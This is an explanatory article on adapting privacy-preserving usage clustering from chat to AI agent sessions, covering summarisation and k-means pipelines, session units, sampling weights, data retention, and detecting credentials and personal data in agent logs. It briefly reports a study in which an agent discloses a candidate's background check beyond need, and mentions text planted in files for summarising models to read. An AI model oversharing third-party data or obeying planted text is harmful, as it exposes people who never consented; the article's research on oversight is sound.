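# Privacy-preserving clustering of AI agent sessions

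## How usage clustering works for chat, and what an agent session contains

Usage clustering lets an AI company learn what people do with its model without anyone reading their conversations. A model reads each conversation and summarizes it in a sentence or two, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups, each with a name, a description and a size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the best-documented system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, the name Anthropic (2026) used when announcing a pilot in which outside researchers investigate their own questions using Claude usage data.

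A provider clusters conversations because it holds the transcripts but cannot comfortably read them. People bring private matters and their employers' business to a chatbot. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, add that reviewing conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, that usage data can be useful to competitors, and that users send millions of messages a day, far more than a team could read. A keyword search or a classifier can handle the volume, but it finds only what somebody already thought to look for. Clustering can also find patterns nobody anticipated. Anthropic's public announcement, *Clio* (2024), describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, and the pattern was visible only across accounts.

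The same question now applies to agents, which use software tools as well as write. Anthropic already studies them this way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. But the method was first designed for chat, and its parts are easiest to understand in that context.

### From a conversation to a cluster

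One worked example in the 2024 paper comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A user asked, in rough English, how to make a training program use less of the graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. The conversation is a good one to follow through the pipeline because it is ordinary.

The first stage turns the conversation into answers to fixed questions, called facets. A program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the conversation has. A model answers the others, such as which language people are writing in or what task they want done. For open-ended facets in 2024, Anthropic gave Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, the transcript and one question. The prompt told it to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and any other proper nouns. Anthropic also wrote the opening words of the reply,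 which described it as a "privacy-preserving answer", so that the model would continue from there. In the same prompt, Anthropic told the model to be specific about harmful or sensitive subjects because the safety teams needed that detail. For the WildChat question, the model wrote that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

Next, a second, much smaller model converts that summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Anthropic used all-mpnet-base-v2, a public model whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The pipeline embeds only the summary, so any part of the conversation that the summary leaves out cannot affect the grouping.

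The grouping itself uses k-means, an old and simple algorithm. Given embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it looks for $k$ centre points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make the total squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

K-means starts from provisional centres, assigns every embedding to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. The number of clusters, $k$, can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret, because a spammer who knew them could estimate how large a campaign might grow before it formed its own cluster. They acknowledge that types of conversation blend into one another, but report that k-means worked surprisingly well. It assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, however poorly the conversation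 fits. Each conversation also gets a single description, although Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, span several topics.

The pipeline then enforces a minimum group size, discarding any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Without the account minimum, one busy person's conversations could make up a whole cluster.

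A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) names each remaining cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries from neighbouring clusters that lie closest to its centre. It uses the contrast to write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, again under instruction to leave out private information. It named the cluster containing the GPU question "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

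After that, a model audits the names and descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information. Anthropic's working definition of "private" covers organisations and small communities as well as individuals. The rubric runs from 1 to 5. A cluster scores 1 if it points to one person or a handful, 2 if it points to a particular organisation or institution, and 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Anthropic treats a 3 as acceptable.

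Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so the last stage stacks them into a hierarchy. The system embeds the cluster names and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to suit the children it received. The levels shrink by a constant ratio. With $L$ levels, the target sizes of successive levels satisfy

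$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

so that 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels give a ratio of one tenth and a middle level of 100. The GPU question ends up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", by which point the label could cover nearly anything. The useful information sits near the bottom of the tree, where the groups are also smallest and the privacy risk is highest.

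None of this gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues judged that formal methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one contributor can change the output, fit badly with free-text descriptions. They instead applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence and then measured how much private information remained.

### What the 2024 tests measured

The best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test on artificial chats. Anthropic wrote down 20 broad topics, had Claude invent narrower subjects under each, and generated 19,476 chats from them, spread evenly over 15 languages. The pipeline summarised and clustered the chats without knowing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. The figure is the share of chats that ended up under the right topic; random guessing would have got 5% right. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful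 subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which hurt both the classification and the quality of the artificial chats. Both tests measured only sorting into broad topics, and every chat was generated from a single subject.

Staff also reviewed real data by hand. They judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. When a summary was wrong, it was usually because the model had left out some of the requests in a long conversation with several topics, which was a minor defect for chat.

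A prompted model measured privacy by applying the five-point scale to a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages of the pipeline. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4, which is the basis for the claim that the audit found no private data in the clusters. Summarising produced most of the drop, so the whole design depends on a small model's ability to summarise transcripts without including identifying details.

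The judge in that audit was a model. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 examples and found it right 98% of the time. To make the private examples, people and models inserted fictional personal details into clean cluster descriptions. The test is decent evidence that the judge notices a name or an address, but probably weaker evidence that it notices details that look harmless and identify somebody only when a reader combines them with facts published elsewhere.

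Two limits on these figures matter for agents. The accuracy tests covered facets about topic, and Anthropic now warns researchers against citing them for facets that judge how the model behaved. The privacy results came from individuals on the free and Pro plans. They exclude business customers and everyone using the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), and many agents run through the API.

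Anthropic employees have no access to raw conversations in Clio's research runs. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version for safety work, which lets a small number of authorised staff link its results to individual accounts.

### The parts of an agent session

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents. A tool call is one request by the model to take such an action. The model itself only produces text, so the harness, the software around it, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, tools and any memory it has. Claude Code is a harness, and so is OpenClaw, which people use for scheduling, messages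 and other errands.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. A person asks for something, and the model runs and makes one or more tool calls. The harness appends the results to the record, and the model runs again with everything so far in its context. This repeats until the model answers in plain text and control returns to the person. A step is one run of the model plus any tool calls it makes. A turn is everything the agent does between one human message and the next (*TraceLab* calls this a "request"). The trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps, and the agent session is the whole record, including instructions and replies. Usage varies in the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, treats transcript, trace and trajectory as synonyms.

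A deployment is one customer's or product's use of an agent, and may produce thousands of sessions. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it cannot always tell where a session begins and ends.

By default, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both log the person's messages, the agent's visible replies, every tool call with its exact arguments, and every tool result as raw text, all with timestamps. They also save the model's reasoning in encrypted form. If the agent opens a file or web page, the contents go into the log, including any text an outsider has planted there for a summarising model to read. When Zhu and colleagues released their own developers' logs, they deleted the messages and the tool inputs and outputs rather than trying to clean them, and published character counts in their place.

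Even entries marked as user messages often weren't written by the user. Harnesses insert reminders, skill instructions and requests to condense the history, and may label them as user messages. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of 252,557 sessions from deployed agents, found that people had written 74.8% of the input turns in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw.

Session length varies widely. In the 4,265 sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, the median session has 25 tool calls, the mean is 101, and the 99th percentile is 1,438. At the median step, the model's context contains about 119,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of history. Min and colleagues report an average of 52.4 tool calls for Claude Code, with 62,309 tokens in context at the end. The two samples come from quite different users, which may explain the gap.

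Agents mostly use those calls for work other than writing code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who work in public repositories. More than 45% of the tool calls were shell commands, typed instructions that can copy a file, query a database or restart a server. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also handed part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own transcript.

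People write comparatively little during an agent session. A typical Claude Code session in Anthropic's larger sample has about four turns, and each human message leads to around ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

### An invented example: the payroll repair

The session below is invented, including the company, people and values. Tarnbrook is a haulage firm whose payroll export treats bank sort codes as numbers, so it drops leading zeros and the bank rejects the payments. A developer asks a coding agent to repair the export, which takes 140 steps over three turns. In the first turn, the agent finds the likely fault and asks for permission to query the live database. The second turn begins when the developer agrees, and the third begins when the developer tells the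 agent to deploy. Each turn ends with a plain reply, and the other 137 steps make one tool call each. That is far above the median in Zhu and colleagues' data but below their 90th percentile of 176.

Six of the steps, as they would stand in the log:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `grep -rn "sort_code" payrun/` | `payrun/ledgerbridge/export.py:88: row["sort_code"] = int(code)` |
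| 17 | `cat config/production.yaml` | `host: pay-db.tarnbrook.example`, `user: payrun_svc`, `password: plum-harbour-41` |
| 58 | `psql -c "SELECT full_name, sort_code, net_pay FROM employees WHERE sort_code LIKE '0%'"` | `Miriam Osei, 000001, 2914.60`; `Lars Brandt, 000002, 3120.00`; 210 further rows |
| 93 | edit `payrun/ledgerbridge/export.py` | line 88 is now `row["sort_code"] = str(code)` |
| 131 | `./deploy.sh payrun production` | `payrun 4.12.1 live` |
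| 140 | none (closing reply) | "Sort codes now keep their leading zeros. The corrected export is live." |

The developer never mentioned a password, but the agent opened the configuration file to see which database the export used, and the password was two lines below. `ledgerbridge` is Tarnbrook's name for the program that connects its payroll to the bank, and no other company uses it.

The 2024 pipeline would process this session without difficulty. If asked what task the user wanted done, a model would probably answer that the user asked for a payroll export to be repaired and deployed. That answer is true and contains no names, and k-means would group it with other debugging work. But it would omit the password, the 212 employees and nearly everything else the agent did, and nothing in the closing reply would prompt a summarising model to mention them.

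The pipeline was built for short conversations. Tamkin and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation when they priced a run of 100,000 at $48.81, and a payroll session could easily be sixty times as long. Longer sessions would still be affordable, since reading 100,000 of the average length Min and colleagues report would cost only about $1,600 at those 2024 prices. The pipeline was also designed for conversations with one topic and one person, the account holder. This session includes a debugging job, a database query and a software release, any of which would be a fair answer to the task question, and its log contains the pay of 212 people who may never have heard of the agent. Finally, the pipeline was designed to study words, which is reasonable when a conversation is all that happened, but in this session a change went live in a payroll system, and the agent could have written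 the same closing reply if the deployment had failed.

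## Selecting sessions and deciding what counts as one record

Each time an agent runs its model, the harness sends the provider a separate request, so the payroll repair would arrive as 140 requests. The first stage of the pipeline turns these requests into records. The same repair could become 137 records (one per tool call), three (one per turn) or one. This choice affects every facet answer and every cluster size.

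### What each unit can show

The smallest unit in use is the tool call. For the API half of its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls at random. Claude judged each call together with its context, such as the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. The context for the payroll deployment at step 131 would therefore include the developer's order to deploy, but nothing the agent did afterwards. Tool calls suit questions about which systems agents use, such as databases, payments or email. They are poor at showing how actions combine. An agent might commit a theft by reading a configuration file, querying a table and sending a message, even though each step is ordinary on its own.

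A turn shows delegation, or how much an agent does before a person looks again. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code for this reason. But the message that opens a turn often makes no sense without the earlier ones. The second payroll turn begins with the developer agreeing to a database query, so a summary of that turn alone would start from something like "yes, go ahead".

Sessions are the natural unit for studying goals and outcomes, and Anthropic used them in June 2026 to ask whether people got what they wanted. But people leave sessions open and move on to something else. The public data set that grew out of Zhu and colleagues' work now holds 8,058 sessions. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* reports a median of one human request per session, a mean of 10.1 and a 99th percentile of 161. A single task label on a session with 161 requests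 will hide most of what happened.

A task can also continue into another session. If the bank rejected Tarnbrook's next payroll file, the developer would probably open a new session, and an analyst would need both sessions to see that the first repair had failed. A pipeline that randomly and independently selects 1% of sessions has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting both sessions of a two-session task.

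The largest unit is the deployment. Grouping sessions this way can show which tools a customer gives an agent and whether a fault recurs in one product. It distinguishes ten thousand sessions with the same mistake in one deployment from the same number spread across ten thousand deployments. A deployment record is about one organisation, so it is the hardest kind to describe without identifying anybody.

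### Why a provider cannot reliably join API requests

Anthropic's main API keeps no memory between requests and does not require a session number to link them. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the caller sends the full history every time, and that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude.

A provider could try to infer from content which requests belong to the same session, since each request in a simple session begins with the whole of the previous one. This would often work. Across the SyFI TraceLab sessions, about 95% of the input tokens in Claude Code and 96% in Codex repeated the start of an earlier request closely enough for the provider to reuse its stored computation. But matching could fail when a harness condenses or trims the history, because the next request no longer contains the whole of the previous one. The context shrank at 20.9% of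 the Codex steps that began with a user's message, compared with 1.3% in Claude Code. Matching on the opening text could also join unrelated users' sessions, because every session in a deployment may open with the same instructions.

Timing is a worse guide to which requests belong to the same session. A customer may serve thousands of people through one API key, so many sessions can run at once. Even for one person, a tenth of the waits for a human message in SyFI TraceLab's Claude Code data lasted longer than about 15 minutes, and a rule that closed a session after 15 minutes of silence would split the session at each of those waits. Some sessions also have no complete copy at any provider, because a run may switch to another company's model partway through. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* lists "provider fallbacks" among the events that its agent software records.

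Claude Code avoids most of this because Anthropic writes both the harness and the model, and can link requests within and across sessions. Provider-hosted agents are even easier to handle, because the provider runs the loop and creates the session itself. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes a stored session divided into turns, each with its model responses and tool calls. A provider therefore sees sessions most completely in its own products. Anthropic describes the resulting trade-off between API traffic, which covers thousands of customers but only in fragments, and Claude Code, which provides whole sessions but from one product that people overwhelmingly use for software engineering.

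### Subagents and unattended runs

Even with a complete log, someone must still decide what counts as one record. OpenAI gives a recorded example of a single turn, lasting 1 minute 37 seconds, in which the main agent starts two subagents. The three agents run the model 11 times and make 10 tool calls. Six of those calls only start, message or wait for other agents. The subagents make three of the other four calls, to run a command and fetch two documents, and use 49% of the tokens.

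If the pipeline kept only the main agent's thread, it would lose the command and both fetches, except for what the subagents reported back. Treating each agent as a separate record would produce one whose only action is a command, with the person's original request in another record. The subagents also work at the same time, so the trajectory branches and has no single correct order. Over an API, a subagent that starts with a fresh history looks like a new session. This probably happens often, since Baumann and colleagues found that subagents are common.

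In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a script can supply the prompt, so there may be no person whose messages mark the turns. An agent that checks a mailbox every ten minutes might create 144 sessions a day or one session that never ends, depending only on how the harness is configured. Several runs may also be parts of one larger job, so Anthropic lets the calling program pass Claude Code a trace identifier that makes the agent's work appear inside the program's own record. Interactive sessions ignore these identifiers because they might pick up a stray one from the surrounding system.

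### Identifiers, and what they would reveal

The obvious remedy is for the harness to attach a random session number to every request, along with the parent's number if a subagent is calling. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides much of what this requires. Docker's agent software passes a trace identifier in a standard header, so a whole run forms one connected tree. Claude Code can send the same header to Anthropic's API, but only if the customer has turned tracing on. By default, it doesn't send the header when requests go through another provider. Claude Code normally starts a new trace with each user prompt, so the header groups requests into turns. Grouping turns into a session also requires a session identifier, which Claude Code's exported traces include, according to *Claude Code*, a guide by the monitoring company Last9.

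A random number doesn't identify anyone by name, but the requests it links still reveal a customer's working hours, the length of its jobs, its use of subagents and how often a person steps in. Full traces reveal far more. The fields that Last9 lists include the user's email address. Anthropic lets administrators add labels such as team or cost centre, and hides prompts and tool contents unless the customer chooses to record them. But for its Office add-ins, Anthropic includes prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses in the traces it sends to a customer's own collector. Those traces are useful to the customer's security team, but a provider that collected them for research would recreate the privacy problem it was trying to solve.

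Researchers have also proposed identities that follow an agent from one service to another. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) defines an ID as an identifier plus attributes, and proposes linking each "descendant" instance to the one that created it, which would solve the subagent problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token, a common kind of login token, does not link a subagent to its creator or connect one agent's activity across different services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments and the public could receive statistics, built from such identifiers, on how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

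A lasting identifier can also be used to trace the customer over time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes logs that pair a permanent identifier with a readable name. Its example name includes the agent's function, a financial company, a version number and a label showing that the agent is in production. An auditor inside that company would want all of this information, but clustering does not need it. A random session number with a parent link, deleted once the pipeline has assembled the record, would solve most of the joining problem. Following tasks across sessions requires a longer-lasting identifier, which makes the privacy risk harder to avoid.

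### The same activity, sampled three ways

Suppose that deployment A has 1,000 sessions of 200 tool calls each, and deployment B has 10,000 sessions of 5 calls each. A makes 200,000 calls and B makes 50,000. Suppose also that a person approves the agent's actions in 90% of A's sessions and 10% of B's. The share of activity with human approval then depends on the unit:

| Unit sampled | Share from A | Share with human approval |
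|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 80% | 74% |
| Sessions | 9% | 17% |
| Deployments | 50% | 50% |

All three figures are correct. The first describes the volume of agent activity, the second the typical piece of work, and the third the typical deployment. A sample of calls doesn't support claims about "most agent sessions". Anthropic acknowledges that its API sample over-represents deployments with long chains of calls, and says the sample reflects the volume of activity.

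Weights can convert one view into another. For each sampled call $j$, let $m_j$ be the number of calls in its session, and let $y_j$ be 1 if that session has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of sessions with the property is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{session}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j/m_j}{\sum_j 1/m_j}$$

In a sample of 1,000 calls, about 800 come from A and 200 from B. Weighting each call by $1/m_j$ gives A a total of 800/200 = 4 and B a total of 200/5 = 40, so A gets its correct share of 4/44, or 9%. Replacing $1/m_j$ with $1/(m_j n_j)$, where $n_j$ is the number of sessions in the deployment, gives deployments equal weight.

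The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted calls now dominate it. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 241 here. The 1,000 calls therefore give at most about as much precision as 241 sessions drawn directly, and less where several calls came from one session. Real data are at least as lopsided as the example. SyFI TraceLab reports a mean and percentiles that imply the shorter half of the sessions contains at most about 8% of the calls.

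The more serious difficulty is that the formula requires $m_j$, the length of the session, which a provider that cannot join API requests does not know. The provider could partly get around this by keeping only the sampled calls with no earlier call in their history, because every session that uses tools has exactly one first tool call. In the example, that leaves about 4 calls from A and 40 from B, which are the right proportions, without linking any requests. But subagents and condensed histories would also be counted as new sessions, and a first call shows only how a session began. Sampling whole sessions directly is better when the provider has them.

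### Traffic that never reaches the pipeline

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of sessions that had no chance of selection. Contracts, privacy settings and product design all exclude some sessions, and the rules depend on how the customer bought the model. The table combines terms from Anthropic's *Data usage*, which covers Claude Code, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's published API terms.

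| Traffic | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, consumer plans | Five years if the user allows training on it, otherwise 30 days |
| Claude Code, commercial plans | 30 days as standard |
| Claude API | Prompts and outputs not kept by default; 30 days for the most capable models |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features store more |
| Zero data retention, either company | No prompts or outputs after the response, with exceptions for some features, models and legal duties |
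| Hosted agents, either company | Session data until the customer deletes it |

Anthropic's terms are not quite consistent about developers who run Claude Code through an ordinary API key. Neither company trains on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. A company may also keep data without studying it. For the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic excluded all Team, Enterprise and API data, and drew its Claude Code sample only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

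Leaving out business and API customers removes many of the agents that work inside company systems, answer the public or handle other people's records, so a consumer-only study will probably underestimate how often agents take consequential actions. The effect of the consent rule is harder to predict. Someone who uses a personal plan for an employer's code has a good reason to refuse consent, while a hobbyist may not care. The rule can also distort trends, because after 30 days ordinary retention leaves only the transcripts of consumers who opted in. A study that compares old months with recent ones therefore has to apply the consent filter to both.

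Zero retention removes customers with strict confidentiality duties from the sample. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for Covered Models, which include every version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, are visible only across many requests. Firms with zero retention can keep it on older models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for some of them on the new ones. A comparison of old and new models based on retained traffic would therefore compare partly different customers.

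OpenAI accepts the same argument about patterns across requests but has chosen a different design. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which may be enough to act on abuse but is too little to write a cluster description. To study these customers, a provider would have to summarise and group their sessions on that infrastructure, or leave them out.

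A provider can sometimes measure usage even when it cannot read the sessions. Under zero retention, Anthropic may still keep Claude Code usage statistics if the customer leaves metrics logging on. Anthropic turns those metrics off by default on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, where the cloud company handles the data, so much of that activity is missing from the usage totals too.

Unattended runs, by contrast, are missing because researchers have not yet worked out how to measure them. Anthropic restricted its June 2026 study to interactive sessions and describes the excluded non-interactive use as "a substantial share of activity". Findings about how people and agents divide decisions therefore apply only to sessions with a person in them and leave out the agents with the least supervision.

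If a fraction $u$ of all sessions is invisible and the visible ones show some behaviour at rate $r$, the true rate $R$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$(1-u)\,r \le R \le (1-u)\,r + u$$

If $r$ is 10% and $u$ is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The problem is worse for rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of visible sessions and only 5% of sessions are hidden, its true rate could be as high as 5.1%. Sampling more visible sessions does not narrow this range.

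## Finding and removing files, credentials and other people's data

Much of an agent session is material the user never typed and may never look at. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, a guide to uploading agent logs to the company's site for models and datasets, warns that a log can include command output, local paths, screenshots, secrets, private code and personal data. It advises redacting a log before publishing it, or keeping it private. A provider that clusters sessions has to do the same redaction on far more logs, without a person reading each one.

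### What a session holds, and who could consent

The table covers material that agents pick up and chats seldom contain.

| Material | Whose interest is at stake | Could they have consented? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The employer or other owner | Yes, by contract; an employee on a personal plan usually can't do it for them |
| Configuration files | The employer, and the outside services the files name | The employer could; the outside services could not |
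| Keys and tokens | The account owner, and everyone whose data the key unlocks | Only the account owner |
| Command output | The employer, and other people who use the machine | The employer could; the others rarely |
| Database rows | The customers, patients or staff in the rows | Almost never |
| Emails | The user and everyone who wrote to them | Only the user |
| Screenshots | The user, and anyone visible in another window | Only the user |
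| Memory files | The user, and people mentioned in earlier sessions | Only the user, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose |

Third-party data (information about people or organisations other than the user) is the hardest to justify collecting. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 936 office tasks with invented data to test whether agents share more information than they should. In one, a recruiter asks an agent to send an update about a job candidate, and the agent finds the candidate's background check and discloses it to the hiring manager. A real candidate might have agreed to the check but is unlikely to have agreed to an AI company analysing it.

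Researchers who publish agent sessions usually get consent from the developer. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions only from people who had switched on a logging tool made by the company Entire. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, researchers told volunteers that model providers would receive their sessions, and deleted the uploads afterwards. Neither arrangement covers a colleague whose name appears in an error message. Sessions can also be collected lawfully without consent. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a security-testing agent that sends its logs to its maker unless the user opts out. The maker relies on its "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although a security tester's logs are largely about other people's systems.

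In the payroll session, the developer approved the database query, and Tarnbrook could have agreed to research use of its sessions. The 212 employees had no say in either decision. The provider can't easily ask them, because it knows only Tarnbrook's account.

Credentials need separate treatment because they can give access to more data. Someone who found the password `plum-harbour-41` in the log might be able to read the whole payroll, not just one employee's salary. Credentials also end up in unexpected places. Claude Code saves the commands that a developer has permanently approved, including any credentials in them, in a hidden local file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), which reports a study by the security firm Lakera.

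Memory files carry private data across sessions. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that stores a user's medical restriction. The same fact can pass into a summary, a revised prompt or a reusable skill, and deleting the original record leaves those copies in place. A pipeline may therefore encounter the restriction in a session about an unrelated topic.

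### What researchers have found in agent logs

The largest count comes from Mayoral-Vilches, who scanned 230,935 sessions collected over 14 months. The scan searched prompts for strings in known credential formats and discarded most that looked like placeholders. It found at least one credential in 1,059 sessions, or 0.46%. It also found internal host names, storage locations or similar details in 0.76% of sessions, which may include some of the same ones. Many of these details were generic names or training targets, but the storage locations belonged mostly to production systems, including some in finance and healthcare.

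The 0.46% is probably an underestimate because it counts only credentials in recognisable formats, such as OpenAI and GitHub keys, and would miss an ordinary password like Tarnbrook's. The users were security specialists, and other developers may be more or less careful.

Counting matches instead of sessions can make leaks look far more widespread, because the same secret may appear many times. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions, and one Anthropic key 109 times in a single session. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar concentration on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A scan of public posts found 25,376 possible security problems, including 572 strings shaped like API keys from 101 agents, but a single agent accounted for 8,118 of the total. A match also doesn't mean that a key still works. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub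 that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid.

People who clean their logs before sharing them still miss sensitive data. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses from real users' sessions in logs that developers had made public. This data was in encrypted passages that the developers could neither read nor clean. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a dataset built from the already redacted sessions of Baumann and colleagues. Another cleaning pass replaced email addresses and removed raw session logs that developers had saved in their own repositories.

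### Patterns and randomness tests

Pattern matching is the oldest method and requires the least computation. A rule describes the format of a credential, such as a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of characters, and the scanner replaces any text that matches. It works well on keys that companies designed to be recognisable.

Even when credentials follow published formats, small differences in the surrounding text can cause pattern-based scanners to miss them. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tried popular scanners on 400 test credentials in such formats. Gitleaks found 80% and TruffleHog 60%. Gitleaks rejected a valid key when it was directly followed by any of eight common characters or endings, out of 16 tested. TruffleHog missed every Amazon access key that stood alone, but found them all when the matching secret key was nearby. An agent can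 easily separate the two keys by printing one in step 12 and the other in step 40.

Scanners do no better on deployed applications. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested them on live web applications, where developers often compress code until it is barely readable. Two scanners that rely on parsing the code found 20.6% and 32.0% of the known credentials. Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on the apps it hosts, yet *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 2,934 distinct exposed tokens in the source code of 3,209 of those apps.

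Some secrets have no format. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, lists what its pattern scanner can't detect: passwords, database connection strings, several kinds of key and token, and personal data in general. This list covers nearly everything sensitive in the payroll session. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) adds credentials that people write into plain-language instructions, such as "log in as payrun_svc with plum-harbour-41".

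Randomness tests try to catch keys whose format nobody has listed. Keys are usually random, while words and program names repeat letters, so the scanner calculates the entropy of a string from the share $p_c$ of each character in it:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entire's *Security & Privacy* describes how the company's logging tool redacts any run of ten or more letters and digits with an entropy above 4.5 bits. A string of $n$ characters has an entropy of at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so only strings of at least 23 characters can exceed the threshold ($2^{4.5} \approx 22.6$). The rule therefore misses Tarnbrook's password, which has 15 characters and an entropy of about 3.5 bits. It also misses hexadecimal keys of any length, because 16 possible symbols give at most 4 bits.

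Lowering the threshold would catch more keys, but it would also remove more commit hashes and other random-looking identifiers in agent logs. Entire limits false alarms by skipping file-path fields, fields whose names end in "id", and images, and acknowledges that secrets in these places will survive. It also has a rule for settings whose names suggest a password. For a plain `password` label, the documented rule applies inside JSON, a structured data format, when a host and a user appear alongside it. Tarnbrook's file has both but uses a different format, so the rule might not apply.

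Detectors can also miss data that is encoded or split up. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested ten ways to disguise sensitive data in a tool call. After the researchers added a step that decodes base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, the detector reacted to every method except splitting a value across several fields. Splitting can happen without an attacker, since ordinary software splits strings whenever it wraps a line or assembles a login from separate variables.

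A person who knows a secret can search for it directly. Simon Willison's tool for this takes the actual keys and looks for them in a folder, including in common escaped forms (Willison, 2026, *scan-for-secrets 0.1*). A provider doesn't have a list of its customers' passwords, but a harness running on the customer's machine could run the same check before sending anything.

Published recall figures can also be misleading. An earlier *NovaFabric* (2026) paper withdrew a reported recall of 100% because the test sessions contained no secrets. In the one scenario with a planted token, the scanner missed it in all ten runs. The paper attributes the misses to the test, because the token didn't have a form the scanner was built to find.

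### Trained recognisers, rewriting and allowed lists

Names and addresses have no fixed format, so detecting them calls for a model trained on labelled examples. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluates one such model, released openly by OpenAI, on 32 datasets. The model was best at detecting email addresses, followed by phone numbers, account numbers and street addresses, and worst at detecting people's names. The 212 names in the payroll log are therefore the kind of data it detects least well.

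Personal data in agent sessions also appears in a form that is hard for scanners to recognize. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes tests on synthetic text, including medical consultations and legal questions, which looks little like a query result such as `Miriam Osei, 000001, 2914.60`. The column heading that identifies the last number as net pay is in the query, so a scanner that handles tool calls and results separately would not connect the two. A heading or a folder such as `/home/miriam.osei/` can also contain a person's name. Entire's tool stores the paths of the files a session touched exactly as written.

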